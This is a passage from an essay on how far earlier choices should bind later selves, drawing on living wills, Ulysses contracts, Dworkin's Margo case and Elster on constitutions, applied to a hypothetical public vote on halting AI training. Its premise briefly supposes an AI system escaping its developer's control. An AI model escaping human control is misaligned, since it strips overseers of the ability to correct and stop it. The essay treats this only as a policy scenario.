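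Other defenders hope that writing a living will at least gets patients and doctors talking about death. When James Tulsky and colleagues recorded such conversations, the median length was 5.6 minutes, and doctors did most of the talking. The National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning* attributes part of the failure of past efforts to poor conversations, often held in a hurry or a crisis.

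Recent reviews express less confidence in instructions written long in advance. Murali and colleagues want planning to prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise. The 2026 review of heart failure patients also recommends treating planning as a continuing process.

Frequent updating also has a weakness, because the latest wish may not be the most lasting. Someone who revises a living will two weeks after leaving hospital might record a wish that fades within months. Asking again helps most when people's wishes have changed because they have adapted to their condition or have better information.

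### Changing one's mind

The law makes it harder to refuse treatment in advance than to withdraw the refusal. The Psychologist sets out the conditions that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 places on adults in England and Wales who refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. They must have the capacity to decide, and must state in writing which treatments they refuse and in what circumstances. They must also state that the refusal applies even if it shortens their life, and sign it in front of a witness, who signs too. To withdraw the refusal, they only need to have capacity and say that they are withdrawing it. Many American states go further and let patients revoke a living will whatever their mental condition.

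This asymmetry makes sense if wrongly withholding treatment is worse than wrongly giving it. Patients can usually refuse to continue treatment they don't want, but death from withholding treatment they did want is irreversible.

Capacity means being able to make a particular decision at a particular time. The Act presumes that people have it unless there is evidence that they don't. They lack it if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it for long enough, weighing it or communicating a choice. Strong emotion alone does not show that someone lacks capacity. A woman who refused anaesthesia in her birth plan can therefore normally still have it if she asks during labour.

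The Act also allows doctors not to follow an advance refusal if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the patient failed to anticipate something that would have changed the decision, such as a new and much gentler treatment. This clause, which the 90-day rule lacks, in effect distinguishes a change in the facts from a change in the patient's feelings.

A Ulysses contract works differently because it is meant to stop a change of mind during a crisis from taking effect. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), a comparison of three European countries, describes people who consent in advance to compulsory admission and treatment under conditions they specify. Such contracts suit people whose capacity comes and goes, as it can in bipolar and psychotic disorders, and who expect to refuse treatment when unwell. Clinicians therefore have to judge whether the person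 has lost capacity or has reconsidered.

Dutch law has provided for these contracts since 2008, with new rules from 2020. In an interview study also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note that little evidence exists about how the people involved see these directives. According to the three-country comparison, psychiatric advance directives significantly reduce involuntary admissions, but this result is not specific to those with a self-binding clause.

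Unlike voters planning for an AI accident, people with a recurring illness can also draw on earlier episodes when they write such a contract. They may remember which treatment they refused last time and what happened next.

### From one patient to a whole public

Doctors and families find it hard to recognise that a patient is dying, and wait until the patient is hopelessly ill. Under the referendum, officials who keep hoping that engineers will regain control of an AI system might similarly wait to declare an escape until the damage is obvious. By then, a halt might achieve much less.

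Vague wording is also a problem for both living wills and public rules, but it is easier to handle in a public rule. Fagerlin and Schneider compare living wills with statutes. Legislators cannot foresee every case either, so they leave some discretion to officials and courts, while a patient's relatives have neither the training nor the time to interpret a living will in that way.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A living will mostly guides the care of people who can no longer decide, but voters can still decide after an accident. If a country treated them as the law treats patients with capacity, their latest wish would prevail. Keeping the halt in place against that wish would make the rule more like a Ulysses contract. But no clinician could certify that the electorate had lost capacity, and most frightened voters would easily pass the test in the Mental Capacity Act. Any limit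 on repeal would therefore have to be one that doesn't depend on incapacity, such as a waiting period that applies whether or not people are frightened.

A patient's refusal of a ventilator also mainly affects that patient, whereas the halt would bind people who voted against it. The right to control one's own treatment therefore cannot justify the halt, even if every supporter predicted their own wishes perfectly.

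Finally, changes of preference that matter a great deal to individual patients may cancel out in a vote. If 60 out of 100 voters support the halt in the spring, and 15 supporters and 15 opponents switch sides after the accident, 30 people have changed their minds but support is still 60%. The 71% stability of patients' preferences is therefore a poor guide to how far the result of a referendum would move. A shift in the same direction, like the one after a stay in hospital, would matter much more. If it also faded within months, as that one did, the result of a second referendum would depend on whether it was held two weeks or six months after the accident.

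## Which preference should count

Suppose a referendum two weeks after the accident would close the data centres for years, and one held six months later would reopen them. Even a perfect measurement of this gap would not show which result the country should follow. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that in end-of-life care, empathy gaps "do not imply which preference is correct". They describe a study in which Bryce and colleagues asked people how much of their life they would give up for a better death, with less pain and more support from their family. The median answer was 21.6 months among people under 40 and zero among older people. These figures are consistent with younger people underrating the months they offered to give up, or with older people being too afraid of death to see what a better one was worth.

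### Four meanings of "what people would want"

A common complaint about advance choices is that they don't reflect what people would want when the moment arrives. "What people would want" could mean what they choose while frightened or angry, what they would choose if they knew the new facts but were calm, what they endorse afterwards, or what an informed sample of them would choose after deliberating at the time.

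All four can differ. Suppose again that investigators trace the escape to a flaw in every model already in use. The answers in this table are invented.

| Meaning | Answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What voters choose while frightened | Close every data centre for several years | The fear may pass within weeks |
| What they would choose calmly, knowing the new facts | Lift the halt and repair the models in use | Nobody can observe this choice directly |
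| What they endorse a year later | The 90 days | People may come to accept whatever happened |
| What an informed sample chooses after deliberating | A 30-day halt, then inspections | Its members may no longer think like other voters |

The frightened voters think the 90 days are far too short, the people in the sample think they are too long, and the same public is content with them a year later. Anyone who says that the spring vote misrepresents the public should therefore say which of these answers they have in mind.

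Later approval may favour whatever the country happened to do. This weakens it as a standard, even though it looks like the fairest one because people by then know how things turned out and are no longer afraid. Supporters of Ann Richards warmed to George Bush within a month of his victory, before he took office. Voters may likewise come round to the halt if it holds, or to its end if parliament lifts it. Their approval also comes too late to guide anyone on the night.

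The deliberating sample would at least exist at the right time. Its members could spend two weekends hearing from engineers, unions and bereaved families, which most voters would never do. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) describes a similar idea that the Abbé Sieyès put to the French assembly of 1789. Sieyès argued that delegates should not simply follow the lists of wishes they had brought from home, because a common will forms only when people make proposals, listen and change their minds.

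Whether the sample meets in public or in private would affect what it decides. According to Elster, the framers of the American constitution debated in secret partly so that they could change their minds more easily. In Paris, where the assembly met in public, radicals circulated the names of those who opposed their measures, and many delegates voted against their convictions out of fear. But delegates who meet in private have less need to argue from the public good and are more likely to bargain over their interests. Members of a citizens' panel that met on television a week after a fatal accident could easily face pressure like that in Paris to vote against their convictions.

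### The case for the calm voter

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to keep him tied to the mast or the one now begging them to let him go. *The intimate contest for self-command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), opens with the same story. Schelling treats self-control as a contest between two versions of one person, as when a smoker destroys his cigarettes in disgust and a few hours later is out looking for an open shop.

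Most people side with the Ulysses who gave the order. The philosopher János Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out what this judgment assumes. Ulysses thinks clearly when he gives the order but will not when he hears the song. He identifies with his earlier decision and disowns the later one. His instructions are so precise that the crew do not need to use their own judgment. A defender of the 90-day rule could make the same three claims about the spring voters.

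People think more clearly about some questions when they are calm, but for other questions this is doubtful. A calm voter can probably weigh the drawbacks of a halt against its benefits over ten years better than a frightened one can. But the voter also has to imagine how bad something is to live through, and calm people make the cold-to-hot error when they imagine this. Someone who wants to rely on calm judgment should therefore check whether the question is mainly about long-term consequences or about what the experience is like.

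People often return to their earlier view, which suggests that it was really theirs. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) includes a passage from Spinoza in which Ulysses thanks his crew afterwards for obeying his original order. The women in the childbirth study also went back to refusing anaesthesia after the birth. But if calm people cannot appreciate pain, a woman who is calm again is no better able to appreciate it than she was when she first refused, so her second refusal is weak evidence that the first was right.

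Ulysses could give precise instructions because the goddess Circe had told him what the Sirens would do. The spring voters, by contrast, have to write a rule for an accident that nobody can describe, and a very strict rule may fit it badly. *Ulises revisitado*, an essay by Elster on the same theme, gives the example of a treatment for drug problems once available in Norway. Patients could enter freely but not leave for three weeks. Someone might sensibly refuse to enter in case an emergency came up at work, knowing that the staff would take any plea to leave as an excuse. Officials who had orders to ignore every request to lift the halt would be in the same position as those staff.

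The Ulysses story makes the calm self look more authoritative than it usually is. Ulysses knew beforehand that giving in to the song would kill him, and the danger ended once his ship had passed the island. A voter who wants to extend or lift a halt may be wrong, but there is no comparable evidence that she is.

### Margo and the later self

The opposite view is that people should be free to abandon their earlier instructions, or even that others should ignore the instructions for them. Philosophers have tested this view on the case of Margo, an Alzheimer's patient who seemed remarkably happy to the medical student who visited her. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia,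 which antibiotics would cure.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that which preference should count depends on why we should respect people's choices, and he compares two reasons. On the "evidentiary view", we respect choices because people usually know their own interests best. On the "integrity view", we respect them because people have a right to shape their lives according to their own values, even if they choose badly.

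On the evidentiary view, forecasting errors seriously weaken the authority of Margo's document. Dworkin himself says that people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. The errors matter much less on the integrity view, which he prefers, because Margo could decide what kind of life she wanted to have led without predicting how pleasant dementia would be. Evidence about the impact bias therefore weakens an advance choice only to the extent that the choice relied on predicted feelings.

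Dworkin later based a similar argument on the distinction between "experiential" and "critical" interests. Bae explains the distinction with golf in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. A casual player has an experiential interest in golf, because its value lies in enjoying it, and people who don't enjoy it are not making a mistake. Critical interests concern things whose absence makes a life genuinely worse, such as autonomy. Margo's pleasure in her days is an experiential interest. Dworkin thinks her critical interest in the shape of her whole life generally comes first, so doctors should follow the document.

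The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives. She starts from the point that Margo did not know, when she signed, what her life with dementia would be like. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser supports this point with research on affective forecasting errors. She adds that many patients adapt to dementia, and that they may have forgotten the values behind their instructions.

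*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that ignoring Margo's document for that reason would be unjustifiably paternalistic. This is a fair answer if she accepted the risk of being wrong. It is less convincing if she refused treatment only because she expected to be miserable, since she would have had no reason to refuse it if she had known she wouldn't be. Some people also know far more than others about what they are refusing, for instance because they nursed a parent with dementia for years.

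Dresser also relies on the claim that doctors and families have duties to the vulnerable person in front of them. Few people would find it easy to let a contented woman die of a curable illness because of a form she cannot remember. Dworkin can reply that the woman who signed the form is the same person, and that treating her only as she is now ignores most of her life. But he admits that many of his arguments would fail if she were not the same person.

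Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that many patients with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even if they need help to act on what they value. Both sides tend to assume instead that the present Margo has pleasures but no values. If she still cares about something beyond her own comfort, her current wishes have some of the authority that Dworkin reserves for her earlier ones.

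The position of frightened voters is much closer to another of Dworkin's cases than to Margo's. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. When he needs blood to live, he pleads for it. Dworkin would give him the transfusion, even if everyone was sure the man would be appalled by his decision the next day. Dworkin would refuse it only if the man had lost his reason, for example in the accident that injured him, and had not changed his mind while still competent.

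So Dworkin, who defends earlier selves more firmly than most, would not let them overrule a later self who is competent but desperate, even if the later self is afraid of dying and certain to regret his choice. If the same principle applied to voters, the spring majority could not bind the public just because people were now afraid. But the Witness was deciding about his own blood transfusion. If a frightened voter's choice endangers other people, they have reasons to hold her to a rule that don't depend on whether the rule expresses her true wishes.

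### The Russian nobleman

These cases all involve fear, enchantment or illness. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case without any of these. In the case, as quoted in *Parfit and the Russians*, a young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist.

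In Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), the man has lost his ideals by the time he receives his inheritance. He asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. But she thinks the man she promised no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

The arguments from clear thinking and later approval don't help her. The older man is calm, competent and probably better informed about running an estate. His new views are likely to last, so she cannot expect him to thank her later. In Loewenstein's formula, his tastes have changed but his visceral factors have not. Any authority the young man has over him must come from something other than the advantages of a cold state.

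Parfit's theory of identity offers one possible source. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that the connection between a person's earlier and later selves is a matter of degree, and that past commitments bind less when it is weak. The older man would then be less bound by promises he made himself, since they would be partly someone else's. But the more he has changed, the weaker his claim to be the person who can release his wife from her promise.

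In a version of the case with the politics reversed, a young landowner intends to keep his estates, fears he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise to stop him giving them away. Years later he begs her to let him help the peasants. Anyone who thinks this wife should give in, but the wife in the original case should stand firm, is relying on the merits of giving land to the poor and not on the authority of earlier selves. Reactions to the 90-day rule may have the same weakness. People who think AI is dangerous may trust the calm public when it votes for a halt and the frightened public when it wants a longer halt.

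The voters might also change their minds slowly, without an accident, if over two years they got used to AI systems at work and lost interest in halting them. They would not be in a hot state when the trigger came, so correcting for fear would not restore their spring preference. A country could still hold them to the rule, but it would need the kind of reason the Russian's wife has, such as a promise to someone who relied on it.

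### What fear can teach

The case for the calm voter also assumes that emotion makes judgment worse, but emotion can improve it. Suppose a minister has read, and believes, that a failure of ambulance software could kill 40 people. On the night of such a failure, she listens to a recording of a man waiting for help that never came. She learns nothing new about how often these failures occur, but her fear and distress may help her understand for the first time how bad 40 deaths would be.

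Vivid material might also give her a lopsided view. Nobody can play her a recording of the people who will lose their jobs during a long halt, or of the patients who will wait longer for a drug that AI would have helped to find. Emotion can help her grasp how bad one outcome is while the others stay abstract. To compare them fairly, she would have to imagine all of them equally vividly or set all the vivid material aside.

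Researchers have looked for cases in which people decide better in a hot state. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues proposed that emotional reactions carry useful information when a decision is too complex to work out. De Ridder, Kroese and colleagues tested a version of this idea with hunger in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* (2014). They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Two decks paid €100 a card, but their penalties were so large that players lost a net €250 for every ten cards. The other two paid €50 a card but had smaller penalties, so players gained a net €250 for every ten.

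In one experiment, 30 students fasted overnight and played a card game either before or after breakfast. In another, 50 women rated snacks either by how much they wanted them or by price, which changed their appetite but did not significantly change their hunger. The table shows how many of the last 60 cards participants took from the two profitable decks.

| Experiment | Hot state | Cold state |
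|---|---|---|
| Before or after breakfast | 33.4 | 25.9 |
| Rating snacks by appetite or by price | 28.9 | 22.1 |

Someone choosing at random would, on average, take 30 of the 60 cards from the profitable decks. The hungry students therefore did only slightly better than chance, and the women with more appetite did slightly worse. The experiments suggest that the hot groups were less drawn to the losing decks, but not that they had worked out how to win. With so few participants, either measured difference could be much larger than the true effect.

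In a third experiment, de Ridder and colleagues found that hungry people were better at appreciating large future rewards. But in a later study, *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (2019), Skrynka and Vincent tested the same people hungry and full, and found that hunger made them much less patient about food and somewhat less patient about other rewards. The claim that hunger improves decisions about money is therefore poorly supported. The more modest claim, that emotions help people decide, rests mainly on patients with damage to parts of the brain that process emotion, who do badly on decision-making tasks. Even that evidence shows only that people need some emotion, not that emotion as strong as a terrified voter's helps them decide.

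Fear seems to be a worse guide to how likely a harm is than to how much it matters. In an experiment by Lerner and colleagues after September 2001, frightened Americans saw a greater risk of terrorism than angry ones. The risk was the same for both groups, so fear and anger cannot both have led to accurate estimates. A newly frightened voter might reasonably trust her sense that deaths like these matter more than she had realised, but not her sense that the next accident is only days away.

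The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and may also change what they care about. She concludes that people cannot choose these experiences rationally by imagining how good or bad they will be. If living through an AI disaster is like this, the spring voters lack part of what they need to decide, however carefully they think.

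People can ask others who have had the experience, as prospective parents do. Paul would answer that this tells a person how such things usually go, not what it would be like for her. That objection is weaker for a public rule, because the voter is not mainly trying to choose an enjoyable life, and she can learn how many people a halt might save or put out of work without having experienced either. Paul's argument also gives only limited support to the later voter, since someone who has lived through an accident but never through a long halt still cannot judge the halt from experience.

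### New facts or new feelings

Part of this dispute disappears if voters changed their minds because of new facts, such as the flaw in existing models. The spring voters presumably wanted a rule that would reduce the danger, so calm and frightened voters can agree to drop the rule if it would not do so. An exception for unforeseen facts is therefore much easier to defend than one for strong feelings.

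Researchers could partly separate the effects of facts and feelings by randomly assigning some people to read the investigators' findings and some to watch frightening material. Suppose the investigators had found that the developer concealed three earlier escapes, and that these shares of each group wanted a halt of more than 90 days. The figures are again invented.

| | Without the findings | With the findings |
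|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30% | 50% |
| Frightened | 45% | 75% |

Reading the findings raises support by 20 points among calm people, and fear raises it by 15 among people who have not read them. Together they raise it by 45 points, 10 more than their sum. The frightened readers may have given the findings too much weight, or the calm readers too little. The experiment cannot show which, so even with perfect data, nobody could attribute those extra 10 points to facts or to feelings.

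After a real accident, a rough substitute would be to survey people in another country who had followed the same news but were in no danger. Their views would show roughly how calm people react to the facts. But the halt would not harm them either, so a difference in views between the two countries could reflect different interests as well as fear.

Argument can change minds too. In his essay on constitution-making, Elster distinguishes between people who revise their view of the best means because of new information and people who are persuaded to revise their basic aims, which is probably rarer. A voter who hears a bereaved father argue that no commercial benefit justifies such risks may change her aims without learning any new fact or being carried away. The distinction between facts and arousal doesn't cover her case, although people change their minds this way in serious political debates.

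### When a country ties itself to the mast

It is not obvious that a country can bind itself as an individual like Ulysses can. Elster once thought, with reservations, that it could. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he wrote that democracies could be understood as using independent central banks and regular elections to restrain themselves. On this view, voters accept having to wait for an election to dismiss a government because they want protection from their own impulses.

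Elster later took much of this back. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. In *Ulises revisitado*, he says that no electorate ever adopted regular elections to control its own impulsiveness. If voters cannot remove their representatives at will, that probably has more to do with what politicians wanted.

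His examples support Seip. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless it asked for them. The assembly wrote this rule after Louis XVI had twice threatened it with soldiers, and he had no part in the decision. A narrow majority can also bind people who never agreed. If 51% of an assembly want to protect property and expect to lose their majority soon, they can write that protection into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to remove it.

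Elster also points out that almost nothing outside a society can bind it. Someone who inherits money can put it into a certificate that no bank will cash for a year, but only a few outside bodies, such as the International Monetary Fund, could hold a country to a decision. *Parchment and Politics* raises the same problem with the questions of what corresponds to Ulysses's ropes and why a popular president would obey constitutional limits that stood in the way. The 90-day rule would also hold only while enough officials, companies and voters chose to obey it. Elster quotes Tocqueville's warning that too strict a constitution could enrage the French, who should be handled like lunatics who are dangerous to restrain.

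He has not given up the idea entirely. Hungary's assembly deliberately limited parliament's power when it created a strong constitutional court in 1989–90. Delays and special majorities may also usefully restrain a later public, whatever the motives of those who introduced them. But he expects framers to protect a country only from sudden passions, not lasting ones. Bulgaria's 1991 constitution gave ethnic minorities weak protection because the majority in the assembly shared the prejudice against them. Similarly, even a calm public may never write a strict halting rule if it depends heavily on AI for its income.

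A frightened country also often writes the constitution that will bind it when it is calm, which reverses the picture of a calm country binding its excitable future self. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster finds that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis such as a war, a revolution or the collapse of a regime. Sweden's constitution of 1974 is one of the few exceptions. Framers ought to be as calm as possible, since they are writing for generations to come, but they usually work in turmoil.

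If people wait for calmer times, the lack of a crisis may keep them from agreeing on anything. Elster mentions Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where attempts at constitutional change failed because there was no urgent need for it. He suggests delaying when a new constitution takes effect to reduce the influence of short-term motives, but he doubts that countries in crisis can often wait.

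In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the legal theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) asks how a constitution can rest on the consent of the governed if it limits what later generations may consent to. His answer, as Kis presents it, is that people cannot act together until they have settled how to decide. If every losing side could reopen the voting rules, no vote would settle anything. By making those rules hard to change, the framers enable later generations to govern themselves.

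This is a good reason to fix in advance who may lift a halt and by what majority, but a much weaker reason for the halt itself. Jeremy Waldron, Holmes's best-known critic, distinguishes settling a procedure from ruling out a particular decision, and counts only the second as precommitment. A country can have a workable procedure for making decisions about AI without having committed to a 90-day halt.

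Waldron's main objection in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998) is that political communities disagree. Ulysses had lost his mind when he begged for release, but a later majority may have thought carefully and reached another view in good faith. Suppose 60% of voters support the halt in the spring, and two years later 55% want to lift it. The 40% who lost in the spring never bound themselves to it. Those who have changed their minds did, but there is no more reason to call their old opinion the country's true will than their new one. Calling this self-binding hides the fact that some people are restraining others.

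He adds that Ulysses's crew only carried out orders, while judges have to interpret vague principles. An official deciding whether a system has "escaped its developer's control" would also have to use her own judgment, so the public would be submitting to her decision as well as to its own earlier one.

Kis accepts both differences but denies that they settle the matter, because both also apply to elected parliaments. Most citizens may disagree with a law that their parliament passes, and its members use their own judgment. If Waldron's objections ruled out constitutional courts, they would rule out parliaments too, which Waldron does not want. Kis therefore drops the assumption that people think better at one time than at another. He argues that a community can have reason to bind itself to a procedure simply because it is more likely than another to produce good decisions, even if everybody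 is calm and public-spirited throughout.

This justifies precommitment without the Ulysses story, but defenders of the 90-day rule must now show that a fixed halt leads to better decisions than letting parliament respond to each accident, instead of relying on the voters' calm in the spring. People who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that too.

Waldron does allow for a modest restraint. He argues that if the worry is brief panic, a delaying procedure can deal with it and still leave the final decision to a majority. For example, Parliament could be required to vote twice, three weeks apart, before lifting or extending the halt, which would give a four-day fright time to pass. Requiring a second referendum, which takes four months to prepare, would go much further.

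## Ways to make advance choices more accurate

Making parliament vote twice, three weeks apart, reduces the harm if voters wrongly predict what they will want after an accident, but it does not make their predictions more accurate. Researchers have had some success in improving such predictions, though even their better methods leave part of the error. A country that votes on a halt in advance therefore has reason to use both the second vote and these methods.

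### A small dose of the state

The agents who offered too little for other people's coffee mugs had no mug of their own to lose, so Van Boven and colleagues gave some new agents a mug to keep before they made an offer. These agents could not sell their mugs, but said they would ask for $5.91 on average if they could. Agents without a mug thought they would ask for an average of $5.06 if they had one. The agents with mugs offered owners $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 from the others, and earned more money. Even these better offers were probably too low, because owners in the earlier rounds had asked for more than $6.24 on average.

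Upsetting film clips had a similar effect on students who imagined dancing alone, although they still expected to be bolder than the students who faced the real offer actually were. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that some of the gap remained because a film arouses weaker emotions than a waiting audience does.

The clips are a risky remedy because they had nothing to do with dancing. They made people expect to be more timid, which helped because people had overestimated their courage. In Sherman's telephone experiment, people underestimated their willingness to sing, so a frightening clip might well have made their predictions worse. The mug was safer because it put agents in almost the same position as the owners they had to predict.

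The official who must declare that an AI system has escaped will probably fear being wrong in public. A government could hold a rehearsal in which she announces a decision to real reporters while the developer's lawyers contradict her. This would be closer to the real situation than showing her a film about rogue machines.

### Asking people who have been through it

People can also ask someone who has already had the experience instead of trying to imagine it themselves. Psychologists call this surrogation. In a National Science Foundation grant summary, researchers who favour this method say that attempts to improve people's imagination have failed or worked only in limited circumstances.

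Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested surrogation, the use of another person's experience to predict one's own, with 25 students about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile. The others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), seeing the other woman's rating reduced their error in predicting how much they would enjoy the date by 49%. Yet 84% of the women thought the photograph and profile would help them more with a future date.

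In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a fellow student judged their personality unfavourably. A report from someone who had received that verdict reduced their error by 63%, compared with a written description of the personality types. Another National Science Foundation summary reports that the researchers replicated the results in Korea. They also found that people expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', but both kinds were equally useful.

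These experiments concerned feelings about brief events, and each surrogate had been through nearly the same event. No such close match was available for the spring voters. People who lived through pandemic closures might be the best available guide to the tenth week of a halt, and survivors of a sudden industrial accident might be the best guide to the first night. Researchers should use what these people said at the time if they can, because the Americans whom Fischhoff and colleagues followed after September 2001 did not notice that their views had changed.

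Surrogation also works best when people react alike. The researchers quoted in Time say that people disagree little about the sources of pleasure and pain. Public policy divides people much more, so a bereaved father and a laid-off engineer would give a voter opposite advice about the halt, and both might predict her wishes badly. She would need to hear from several people, including some who share her politics and work in similar jobs.

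### Thinking about the rest of the week

A voter who expects to feel terrified for months may be forgetting that she will also be working and putting her children to bed. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tried to correct this error among college football fans. One or two months before a game, 88 students predicted how happy they would be if their team won or lost. About half of them first filled in a "diary" for a day soon after the game, estimating how long they would spend on ten activities, such as classes and meals, and what they would be doing each hour. These students expected the result to affect their happiness less over the following three days than the others did. The diary made no significant difference to predictions for the day of the game.

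A smaller study of 27 fans checked the predictions against what happened. The table shows happiness the day after their team won, compared with each group's usual level on a nine-point scale.

| Group | Predicted change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Without the diary | +1.43 | −0.14 |
| With the diary | +0.08 | −0.54 |

The diary reduced the average error from about 1.6 points to 0.6. With so few fans, the standard test for a difference between the two errors was not significant, but a test of the exact pattern the researchers had predicted was. The fans rated their happiness in general, so Levine's objection to the impact bias applies here too.

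Wilson and colleagues considered that the diary might work because people realise that other activities will distract them from the game, or because they expect the feelings from those activities to cancel out their feelings about the result. Two further experiments about imaginary national events, such as a fatal accident in space, supported the first explanation.

A diary for the seventh week of a halt could therefore help a voter predict how often she will still be thinking about the accident. It would probably not help her predict the first night, when she will be thinking about little else. It could also persuade her that the accident will hardly disturb her life, and she may then conclude, without good reason, that it will hardly change what she demands from the government.

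People overlook adaptation as well as distraction. Walsh and Ayton note in *My Imagination* (2009) that thinking about adaptation has helped healthy people judge life with an illness. Voters might similarly judge a long halt more accurately if they first recalled one disruption they had grown used to and one they had not.

### Asking more than once

People do not seem to correct these errors just by experiencing more events. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, how often participants had experienced an event was unrelated to the size of their forecasting errors. Van Boven and colleagues point out, for example, that even by college age, people badly underestimate how many others will agree to help them if they ask directly, although everyone has made and received such requests.

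The buyers' agents also had to learn again with each new object, even though they received prompt feedback. Van Boven and colleagues link this failure to other research in which people learned what to do without understanding why it worked, so they could not apply what they had learned after a superficial change. Instead of relying on experience, a country could record what its citizens predicted they would want and what they later wanted in several kinds of emergency.

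Such a record could be used even if the citizens themselves learned nothing from it. Take the citizen who would give up 2% of her income for a halt when calm, and who predicts that she would give up 6% when frightened. Suppose that an accident abroad then frightens her, and she tells a pollster that she would now give up 10%. She foresaw half of the change, so α, the strength of her projection bias, is 0.5. Her calm predictions can now be corrected with

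H = (P − αC) / (1 − α)

where P is her prediction, C is what she wants when calm, and H is what she will really want when frightened. Her prediction of 6% becomes (6 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.5, which is 10%.

The correction is accurate only if the estimate of α is. If she were better at predicting her reaction to an accident at home, with an α of 0.25, she would predict 8%, and the same correction would give 14% instead of the true 10%. The correction also works only if the foreign accident frightened her as much as one at home would, and if she learned nothing from it that changed her mind.

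Researchers need to question people in different emotional states. Ten polls in a quiet year would reduce random error, but all ten would record what people think when they are calm. The country would learn more from a poll in the week after an accident abroad, provided that researchers asked the same people again once the accident was no longer in the news.

### What a crisis exercise would teach

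Governments can rarely choose when people are frightened, but they could simulate an emergency. For example, a hundred citizens could spend a Saturday watching invented news bulletins about failing ambulance software and listening to actors playing desperate callers, then vote on how long to halt training.

Simulating a disability can mislead people about what living with it is like. Lock's *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help* describes a study of more than 100 students at the University of Colorado Boulder. Some wore blindfolds while they walked down a hallway, sorted coins and poured water from a jug whose spout was closed. Afterwards they thought less of blind people's abilities, and they expected to take longer to adjust to going blind than the other students expected to.

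In *Crip for a day*, 50 students tried simulations of poor vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. Afterwards they felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with disabled people did not improve.

Simulations like these convey the onset of a disability but not life with it, and a Saturday exercise could have the same flaw. It would give citizens some idea of the first night but not of the tenth week, when the dead are no longer in the news and the layoffs have begun. If citizens voted that evening on how long the halt should last, fear might distort their judgment where calm would have distorted it before, and they might be more confident in their answer because they felt they had lived through the event. The exercise would be more useful for deciding what must happen within hours, such as who can order the halt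 and how much evidence they need.

Arielle Silverman, who led the blindfold study and is blind herself, suggests that a better simulation would teach people good strategies for adapting to blindness. A better crisis exercise would likewise continue past the emergency. The same citizens could return for sessions set on day 30 and day 75, with bulletins about lost wages, delayed medical research and a rival country's progress. They could vote at each session and again a week after the last one. If their answers differed widely between votes, the organisers should report all of them, because an average would hide that people wanted different things at different stages.

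### Rules that make a wrong forecast less costly

Voters can also write a rule that allows for their mistakes. Each common way of doing this protects against one error but may make another worse.

| Device | How it would work for a halt | Error it guards against | Error it can worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | Parliament must debate the halt on a set day, but it continues unless members end it | Failing to foresee new facts or changed wishes | Keeping a halt out of habit |
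| Expiry date | The halt ends on a set day unless parliament renews it | Frightened people's belief that they will always want it | Calm people's underestimate of how long they will want protection |
| Delayed revocation | A vote to lift the halt takes effect only some weeks later | Giving in to a brief surge of impatience or fear of loss | Keeping a halt that new facts have made pointless |
| Cooling-off period | A stricter law passed just after an accident lapses unless parliament confirms it later | Treating the first night's demands as permanent | Dismissing what people rightly learned from the accident |
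| Rising majorities | Each extension needs more votes than the last | Renewing a halt out of lingering fear | Ending a halt that most people still want |
| Standing panel | A small body can suspend the halt if it makes a stated finding | Failing to foresee the facts of the accident | Relying on the panel's own misjudgments |

Expiry dates are stronger than review dates because the halt ends if nobody acts. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Ackerman (2004) criticises Germany's constitution for letting a declared state of defence continue until both houses vote to end it. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* describes American bills that would end an emergency declared by the president after 30 days unless Congress extended it.

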